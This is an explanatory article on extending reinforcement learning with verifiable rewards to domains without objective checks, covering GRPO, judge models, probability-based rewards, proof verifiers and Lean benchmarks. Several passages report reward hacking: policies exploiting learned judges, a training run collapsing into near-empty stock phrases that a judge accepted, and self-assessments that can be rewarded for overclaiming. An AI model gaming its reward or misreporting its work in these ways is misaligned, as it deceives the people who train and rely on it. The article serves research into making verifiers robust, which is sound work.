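# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards where no objective check exists

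## How RLVR works and what is missing outside mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models using rewards decided by an automatic check rather than a human rating. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. The best-known results are in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests. Many questions people ask language models allow no such check. No program can certify that an explanation written in the style of a medical textbook is right, that a forecast for next year will come true, or that one short story is better than another. Researchers have not yet settled whether RLVR can work on such questions or what could replace the check.

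### One step of training

A training step begins with a prompt x, such as a competition problem whose answer is 72. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses. These differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. We can therefore treat the policy as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y.

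Next the verifier scores each response. A verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or grades responses during training. For the competition problem, a few lines of code can extract the final answer and compare it with the reference answer, which the designers hold to be correct. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the loop starts again with new prompts.

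*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways of fine-tuning models, gives the objective in its usual form. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise the expected reward

E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π_θ(y | x),

where R(x, y) is the verifier's score, in the simplest case 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. R usually depends on the final answer alone, although a designer can also reward intermediate steps where a program can check them. Nothing else about the response enters the formula.

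To turn scores into an update, many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how much reward to expect, and credits a response with what it earns beyond the prediction. GRPO does without the second network and uses the average score of the group as the baseline. If G responses to the same prompt receive the rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of response i is

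A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose the policy writes 8 responses and the verifier accepts 2. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each accepted response has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each rejected response has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage, so a muddled step in the middle of an accepted solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

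The size of each advantage depends on how rare success is. If the verifier accepts 1 of 8 answers, that answer has an advantage of about +2.65. If it accepts none or all 8, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. One later variant of GRPO discards these groups, and another drops the division by the standard deviation. With either variant, RLVR still needs a policy that already succeeds sometimes.

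GRPO keeps the update small in two ways. It limits how much changing a response's probability can raise the objective within one update, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

GRPO is separate from RLVR, and its advantage formula accepts any numerical scores. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to scores from a learned reward model, a neural network trained to grade solutions, with 64 responses per question. A designer who has no answer key can use some other score and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. This makes substitutes for the check easy to try, but they may not be any good.

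### Where the method came from

Gupta and Joshi trace the term RLVR to Tülu 3, a recipe published in 2024 for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The recipe combined RLVR with imitation of example responses and training on preferences. RLVR became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions.

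Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions and 16 responses to each. The reward was computed by rule and gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between set markers. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Newer models have since surpassed these scores. The responses also grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps, although the reward did not depend on length or checking.

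DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training because, in its experience, policies learned to exploit them during long runs. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also needed training on general requests, where no rule could supply the reward, so the company used reward models fitted to preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage because it had found that longer training against them could lead to exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and calls scaling pure reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge.

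### The contrast with human preferences

The older way to train on requests without an answer key is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset: asked for the president of South Africa, one model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that such things change. The annotator preferred the second response. A reward model r then learns to predict choices of this kind, commonly on the assumption that

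P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The policy then trains to maximise the expected value of r, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

The objective is thus nearly the same as in RLVR, but the reward comes from a different source. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. A preference model can therefore rank responses, but no score marks the threshold for a correct answer. In the South African example, the annotator preferred the accurate response, but the label would have been the same if they had simply liked its tone.

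Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as facing different statistical problems. Training on preferences has to recover a hidden quantity from noisy and conflicting judgements. RLVR has a cleaner signal, but accepted responses may be rare, and the policy has to find them by chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that RLVR applies only where someone can verify outputs objectively, that even there it captures a narrow notion of quality, and that preferences remain necessary for the rest. This is a fair description of RLVR with rule-based checks. Much recent work tries to extend RLVR to other tasks by using a second language model, called a judge, as the verifier, sometimes guided by a rubric (a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt). Each response still gets a verdict, as it would from a rule-based check, but a learned model produces it, so the weakness that DeepSeek wanted to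 avoid can return.

### What the designer wants and what the verifier rewards

To describe what can go wrong, we need a second function besides R. The correctness function c(x, y) equals 1 if response y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it is not. Training raises the average of R, but the designer wants to raise the average of c. For arithmetic problems, R and c almost always agree, so the difference between them is easy to overlook.

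Even in mathematics, someone has to choose c. Gupta and Joshi note that a lucky guess counts as correct if correctness means a right final answer, but as a verifier error if it means valid reasoning. This choice matters to a dispute over what RLVR teaches. Sceptics suspect that it only improves sampling, so that the model solves on the first attempt problems it could already solve given many. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it also extends what models can solve in mathematics and code, and that rewarding only the answer can encourage sound reasoning. They support this with a measure that counts a question as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and correct steps. Grading the steps requires a check beyond the answer key, so the strength of their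 evidence depends on how reliable that check is.

R and c can disagree in two ways. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes every test but crashes on an input that no test covers. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" and the code compares them as strings. The false-positive rate is the probability that R = 1 given that c = 0, and the false-negative rate is the probability that R = 0 given that c = 1.

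Suppose that one of the two acceptances in the earlier group of eight responses was a false positive and one of the six rejections was a false negative.

| Number of responses | Verifier R | Correctness c | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update strengthens the wrong response exactly as much as the right one, and suppresses a correct response along with five bad ones, because it does not use the column for c. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. They interpret the experiments as showing that the harm in practice depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

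Reward hacking occurs when training raises the verifier's reward while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. For example, a policy may learn to pad its answers if the judge favours long ones. Liu and colleagues explain that a low average error in the reward offers little protection, because training steers the policy towards responses that the reward overrates, even if they were rare at the start. As the policy changes, it also produces text unlike any used to test the reward, so the reward's good performance on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence that it will be accurate later in training.

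A further distinction concerns the source of the disagreement. Between c and R there is usually a criterion that somebody wrote down. Let s(x, y) be the verdict that this criterion would give if the verifier applied it perfectly. Then

R − c = (R − s) + (s − c).

The term R − s is verifier error, a wrong verdict on a criterion that may be correct. For example, a judge might tick "advises the patient to seek emergency care" for a response that contains no such advice. The term s − c is specification error, which occurs when the criterion, even if applied perfectly, does not capture what the designer wanted. A rubric that lists five facts to mention but has no line about dangerous advice gives full marks to a response that includes all five facts and recommends a lethal dose. A better judge reduces verifier error but not specification error, and may even apply the faulty rubric more faithfully.

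### Three ways to lack a check

The phrase "no objective verification function" covers three situations, and they differ in what has happened to c.

Sometimes people know the answer to a question but no program can recognise it. For example, the reference answer to why ice floats on water might be that water molecules freeze into an open lattice, which makes ice less dense than the liquid. Matching words would not identify correct responses, because a correct response can use almost none of the words in that sentence and a wrong one can repeat most of them. Here c is well defined and an expert could compute it in a minute, but there is no automatic way to compare the answers. When DeepSeek collected correct solutions as training examples for R1, it included some questions that its rules could not mark, and had another of its models judge each response against the reference answer. Experts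 can audit a sample of such verdicts to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

In other cases c(x, y) has a definite value, but nobody knows it at training time. Examples include whether a certain central bank will cut its interest rate by next June and whether a newly designed molecule will bind to its target. A designer can wait for some of these answers and pay for costly experiments to find others, but many facts about the past left no record and may never be known. The designer can instead reward something that tends to accompany truth, such as agreement among the policy's own responses. Measuring the error rate of such a substitute on these questions would require the missing answers, so its reliability has to be estimated on other questions whose answers are known.

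For other questions, people disagree about whether a single right answer exists, such as which of two poems is better or whether one may break a promise to spare a friend's feelings. Some think these questions have correct answers that are hard to find. Others think they have several acceptable answers, or that the answers are only what particular people prefer. It is therefore unclear whether there is any c for R to approximate. A designer can still write down a criterion and measure how faithfully a judge applies it, but the size of the specification error will depend on who is asked.

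A single prompt can mix all of these. A patient's question may involve a mechanism that textbooks explain, the unknown course of the patient's illness, and a judgement about how bluntly to break bad news. The cases below are therefore only roughly ordered, from questions people can already answer to questions that may have no answer.

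## Known answers that no program can compare

Like the earlier question about why ice floats, many questions in chemistry, law, medicine and economics have known answers that people can word in too many ways for a program to match. Some researchers use a judge to compare the response with the reference answer. Others skip the comparison and reward the policy for assigning a high probability to the reference answer.

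A designer could also rewrite the question as multiple choice, so that a program only has to compare letters. But this changes the task, because a policy can work backwards from the options. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers are expressions such as equations or matrices. OpenAI's o3 then scored 62.9%, down from 69.1%, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B scored 55.6%, down from 69.3%. We would expect some drop, since producing an answer is harder than picking one. But when Aggarwal and colleagues read Qwen's reasoning on one of these problems, they found that without the options it made false assumptions and overlooked a valid case.

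### Rules reject too much, judges accept too much

A judge that has the reference answer does not need to solve the problem. In an example from *General-Reasoner* (2025), the reference solution to a differential equation is 1/y = −x² + Cx, and the response is y = 1/(Cx − x²). The judge is instructed not to redo the question but only to decide whether the two answers are equivalent. It rearranges the reference and correctly accepts the response. A rule could do the same only if a programmer had foreseen this kind of rearrangement.

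Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such rules fail. They had several models answer 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which responses matched the reference. In a sample of 1,000, these labels agreed closely with human judgements. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, so almost everything they accepted was correct. But they accepted an average of only 86% of the correct responses (their recall), and 78% on the hardest collection. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted only 47% of the correct responses. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because these solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms.

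Judges tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model used as a verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. There are exceptions, such as a learned grader that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Judges can be far better than rules on complicated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed, and people who compared the answers by hand sided with o3 in 94%. This comparison leaves out any mistakes that the two verifiers shared.

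Some developers train a model specifically to compare answers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained *xVerify* on answers that many language models had given to questions from existing datasets. *VerifyBench* (2025) compared verifiers across the sciences, and a version of xVerify was right in 96% of chemistry cases, 94% of physics cases and 90% of biology cases. General-purpose models recognised many correct answers that were worded differently, but also accepted some that meant something else.

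Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so a designer can apply them first and send only the rejected responses to a judge. Huang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B this way. It averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. On general science data, where the rules missed more correct answers, the gap grew to 3.6 points.

They then trained the judge on verification examples to improve it. On a fixed set of responses that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Yet the policy trained with the improved judge peaked at 55.6%, lower than the policy trained with the original judge. During training, the improved judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses, as one would expect if the policy had found a way to exploit the judge.

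### Judges that accept near-empty responses

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a simple form of this exploitation when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the reference answer and still accepted these responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the same phrase.

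Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted the near-empty responses and how closely each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary ones. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

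| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary responses, but it accepted two thirds of the near-empty ones. Single-phrase responses are normally very rare, but training can make them common. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems and the judge accepts a certain phrase on 67% of them. The phrase then gets more reward on average than trying to solve the problem, so once the policy has produced it a few times, each update makes it more likely. These numbers are plausible because the policy in the experiment was being trained against Qwen2.5-72B.

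The last row of the table shows one fix. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentences and labelled these fragments as failures. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge rejected nearly all the near-empty responses, although its training data contained none of the test phrases, and its agreement with people did not fall.

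Other repairs worked less consistently. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, without the question, its acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On a broader set of questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts helped on some question sets but raised the acceptance rate on arithmetic to 95.5%.

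The retrained judge's record is good evidence that developers can fix this weakness. It is weaker evidence that the judge can handle full-length answers that are plausible but wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that simple tricks fooled judges that write out their reasoning, while verifiers that output only a verdict were much more robust. They saw no reward hacking when they trained a policy with one of these verdict-only verifiers, but this was a single experiment.

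### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a judge. In their method, VeriFree, a response consists of reasoning z followed by a final answer y. They begin with the strictest possible check, which gives a reward of 1 if y is identical to the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. After the same reasoning, the policy might still give any of several final answers. The expected reward for that reasoning is therefore an average over these answers, weighted by their probabilities:

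Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y*} = π(y* | x, z).

The indicator 1{y = y*} equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum survives. The expected reward is simply the probability that the policy would give the reference answer after this reasoning. Averaging over the reasoning as well gives the whole objective:

E_{z,y}[1{y = y*}] = E_z[π(y* | x, z)].

After the policy writes its reasoning, a program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go and reads off the probability that the policy assigns to each token of the reference answer. The reward is the product of these probabilities. Computing it takes one pass through the network and requires no second model. Because there is no judge to fool, a stock phrase earns a high reward only if the policy would probably give the reference answer after writing it.

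The new reward has the same expected value as exact match but less randomness. If the policy would give the reference answer with probability 0.4 after some reasoning, an exact-match check returns 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. VeriFree returns 0.4 every time. The same holds for the estimated gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. Let G_check be the estimate from one sampled response with exact match, and G_free the estimate from its reasoning alone. For fixed reasoning, the average of G_check over possible final answers is G_free, so the law of total variance gives

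Var(G_check) = E_z[Var_y(G_check | z)] + Var_z(G_free).

The first term on the right is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. G_free therefore never has a higher variance than G_check. It still varies with the reasoning, but no longer with the sampled answer.

VeriFree's gradient also shows what the policy learns:

E_z[π(y* | x, z) · (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z))].

The first term in the brackets makes useful reasoning more likely, and the second teaches the policy to write the reference answer after it. The factor in front makes both effects small when the reasoning leads to a different answer. Some earlier methods gave the second term full weight regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a policy that reasons its way to 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Full weight would teach it to write "6" anyway, and so to give answers that don't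 follow from its reasoning. When they ran two such methods on their general dataset, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

### A correct answer in the wrong words

The derivation assumes that only one string is correct. Suppose the reference answer is "3/4" and, after sound reasoning, the policy would write "3/4" with probability 0.4, "0.75" with probability 0.5 and something wrong with probability 0.1. It would be right 90% of the time, but VeriFree would give the reasoning a reward of 0.4. Worse reasoning that leads to "3/4" with probability 0.5 and to a wrong answer otherwise would get a reward of 0.5, so the update would favour it. This is a specification error rather than a verifier mistake, because the reward is the exact probability of the reference string, but the designer also counts equivalent answers as correct.

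Training partly makes up for this. The second term of the gradient trains the policy to write "3/4" instead of "0.75", so the reward for the sound reasoning can climb from 0.4 towards 0.9. The reward can therefore rise without the reasoning improving. To test how much the form of the answer matters, Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics questions. A small model trained on the extended set did only slightly better. The effect could be larger when the answer is a sentence, because mathematical answers have relatively few common forms.

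Long answers cause another difficulty. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 20 tokens, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0008. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided this by keeping only reference answers shorter than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product with an average. If the reference answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_n, the reward is

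r = (p₁ + … + p_n) / n.

They compare the probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) with (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The second product is five times as large as the first, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. With averaging, a single unexpected word, such as a synonym, therefore lowers the reward much less.

The average is no longer the probability of a correct answer, and it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "demand for the good rises" and each word is one token. A policy whose reasoning leads it to expect "falls" might give the first four words a probability of 0.9 each and "rises" only 0.02, for a score of 0.72. RLPR reduces this problem by subtracting r′, the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and setting negative results to zero. If the policy gave "rises" a probability of 0.5 before reasoning and the other words still 0.9 each, r′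 is 0.82 and the wrong reasoning gets no reward. Reasoning that raises the probability of "rises" to 0.95 gets a reward of 0.09. However, "rises" still counts for only a fifth of the score, and reasoning that merely makes the phrasing more predictable can get some reward too.

Yu and colleagues also leave out questions on which the rewards of the sampled responses hardly differ. They tested each part of the method on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require scientific theorems. The full method scored 55.4%. Without the subtraction it scored 52.7%, and with the product in place of the average it scored 33.5%, which is worse than the model before training. Zhou and colleagues used the product on a dataset with longer reference answers and did not see such a drop. But the two methods differ in more than the reward, since VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, while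 RLPR updates it only on its own responses.

### How well the two methods work

Both groups trained models of at most 8 billion parameters on questions from many subjects. Zhou and colleagues used about 61,000 questions and compared VeriFree with a policy trained with the *General-Reasoner* verifier. Yu and colleagues used 77,000 questions, none classed as mathematics, and compared RLPR with a policy trained with rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are broad collections of multiple-choice questions, and the last three rows average seven benchmarks of general and mathematical reasoning.

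| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained with a verifier | Trained on answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 (VeriFree) |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 (VeriFree) |
| Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 (VeriFree) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 (RLPR) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven benchmarks | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 (RLPR) |
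| Gemma-2-2B, seven benchmarks | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 (RLPR) |

The probability rewards matched or slightly beat the verifiers in these comparisons, and their lead was clearer on Llama. VeriFree did worse than the verifier on some smaller tests. For example, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 42.4% with VeriFree and 44.4% with the verifier.

VeriFree's gains extended beyond mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 66.2% to 73.5% in chemistry, from 31.4% to 37.3% in law, from 60.4% to 64.3% in health and from 69.0% to 74.8% in economics. The policy trained with a verifier improved by similar amounts in law, health and economics. VeriFree's largest advantages over that policy were in computer science and mathematics.

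Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with VeriFree, and the model averaged 49.4% on the seven benchmarks, 4.2 points below RLPR. They used the official code and kept the better of two prompts, but they were still testing a rival method on a model its developers had not tuned it for.

A more direct test compared the rewards with human marks on responses to 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones. Each reward's score was how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. On the general questions, rules scored 0.61 and the *General-Reasoner* verifier scored 0.69. RLPR's reward beat the verifier by at least 20%. The measure somewhat favours a graded reward, because yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties.

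Rules reject many correct answers to general questions, yet in the table Qwen2.5-7B gained almost as much with them (11.7 points) as with RLPR's better reward (12.7 points). A checker that misses correct answers wastes data, but the answers it accepts may be enough to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for their general tests because these are easy to mark. Their results show that training on free-form answers improves reasoning about law or chemistry, but the tests didn't measure how well the policy writes its own answers in those subjects. Yu and colleagues included questions with free-form answers and used language models to mark the harder ones, so their scores depend partly on those models' judgments.

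### Someone still has to know the answer

Judges and probability rewards extend RLVR to answers other than a number or a letter, and the designer doesn't need to foresee every way of writing them. But each of the tens of thousands of questions in these experiments came with a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues name the need for one as VeriFree's main limitation and point out that it rules out even some programming tasks that have tests but no model solution.

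These methods also cannot detect a wrong reference answer. If the reference relies on a repealed law or an outdated treatment guideline, even a perfect judge will reject an up-to-date response, and a probability reward will train the policy to give the old answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as faulty labels, but 16.4% of them turned out to be correct because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker had missed a match.

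When nobody knows the answer, there is no reference answer for a judge to compare the response with or for the policy to make more probable. A designer can use the policy's own most common answer as the reference, but the reward then measures agreement among the policy's own answers and no longer draws on anyone's knowledge.

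## Mathematical proofs without a final answer to check

People can check a mathematical proof without an answer key, even if nobody has proved the theorem before, by checking that each step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions), the theorem's own conditions or earlier steps. Mathematics therefore has an exact standard of correctness, and if RLVR needed only that, proofs should be the easiest place to extend it. A designer can train a judge to read proofs in ordinary language, or have the policy write proofs in a formal language that a program can check.

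### Why the final answer is not enough

Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in its simplest form, and a response crosses out the two 6s to get 1/4. The answer is right and earns the full reward, but the same method would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Other problems have no final answer to compare. If the task is to prove that √2 is irrational, the prompt already contains the conclusion, so a check of the last line would accept any response that repeats it.

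Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted invalid proofs when asked to judge them. OpenAI describes a similar problem in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents its attempts at ten research-level questions. The company says that, unlike short-answer mathematics, such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

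### Training a judge to find flaws

DeepSeek began with 17,503 problems from a website for mathematics competitions. One of its models wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematicians scored a sample. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a judge on these examples. The judge reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis of any flaws followed by a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the judge's reward is

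R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 for a proof that the experts marked 0 therefore earns 0.5. This is ordinary RLVR, with the experts' scores as the reference answers. The trained judge can then score proofs that no expert has seen.

However, the formula ignores the flaws that the judge lists. A judge could correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the score with an error that isn't there, much as the response about 16/64 reached the right answer by an invalid step. DeepSeek therefore added what it calls meta-verification. Experts scored the judge's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second judge to predict those scores by checking whether the reported flaws exist and justify the verdict. The first judge's reward became

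R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where R_meta is the second judge's score. A correct verdict based entirely on invented flaws now earns little or nothing.

On proofs held back from training, the second judge's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The first judge had clearly learned to satisfy the second, so these ratings are weaker evidence of improvement than new expert marks would have been. DeepSeek's final verifier was a single model trained to do both judges' jobs.

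### Rewarding the policy for admitting mistakes

The policy could improve a proof when an outside judge pointed out a flaw, but it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found mistakes. DeepSeek therefore trained it to write a proof and then an assessment of that proof. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the policy gives itself, and m the meta-verification score for its assessment. If the format is right, the reward is

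R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

The table shows the reward when the assessment is otherwise perfect, so that m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that scores its own failed proof 0 gets a reward of 0.24 instead of nothing, but it earns far more by fixing the proof, so the reward encourages it to look for flaws before it finishes. The formula still depends on the verifier's score and not on the true correctness c, so it encourages honesty only where the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a policy that detects the flaw and scores itself 0 receives 0.76, while one that scores itself 1 receives 1.

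As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new examples. At first, experts labelled these with help from the verifier's analyses. DeepSeek later automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and whenever an analysis reports a flaw, several meta-verifications check whether the flaw is real, and the majority result decides. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof receives a score of 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figure.

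Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis had an independent 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, the chance of 64 analyses all missing it would be less than one in a billion. But the analyses come from the same model, so they can all miss the same flaw. If the model never detects a certain kind of invalid step, more analyses will not help, and a proof containing one will enter the training data labelled as correct.

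### The competition results and who graded them

DeepSeek first compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest in every category, but DeepSeek graded the proofs with its own verifier, which favours a model trained to satisfy it.

The competition results are better evidence because people graded the proofs. For each competition problem, DeepSeek generated 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then repeatedly revised the highest-scoring proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

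| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant that year scored 90. The graders were "mathematical experts", not contest officials, and Shao and colleagues do not name them. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, DeepSeek's own experts graded the model, while the rival systems' scores came from the benchmark's creators. Some of the gaps between scores on that benchmark could therefore be due to differences between graders.

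According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the policy usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. The verifier's verdicts thus broadly matched the experts' on the 24 competition problems, but 24 is too few to show how often a wrong proof passes every check. Research proofs are also longer and less like the training examples.

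### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. The kernel can therefore serve as the verifier for a policy that writes in Lean, without a judge or a reference proof.

The kernel almost never makes a verifier error, because it checks exactly whether the proof establishes the formal statement. But someone had to translate the original question into that statement, and the kernel cannot detect a bad translation, which is a specification error.

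Take Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a careless translator attaches the word "prime" to the wrong number and writes:

for every n, if n is even, n > 2 and n is prime, then n = p + q for some primes p and q.

No even number greater than 2 is prime, so no n meets the conditions. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and a policy can prove it in a few lines by pointing out the contradiction. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, although it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. In training, attempts to prove the conjecture itself would presumably fail, so only responses that used the contradiction would get a reward, and the policy would learn to look for mistakes in the question.

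*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A problem about a repeating word (an endless sequence of letters) referred to its minimal period, the shortest distance after which the sequence repeats. The translator wrote that no smaller number was a period but forgot to exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could meet the condition. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the error.

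### The audit of formal benchmarks

To see how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for them. They ran the programs on 13 versions of five widely used problem collections, with 10,318 entries in total. The programs produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a computer could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a contradiction in its conditions.

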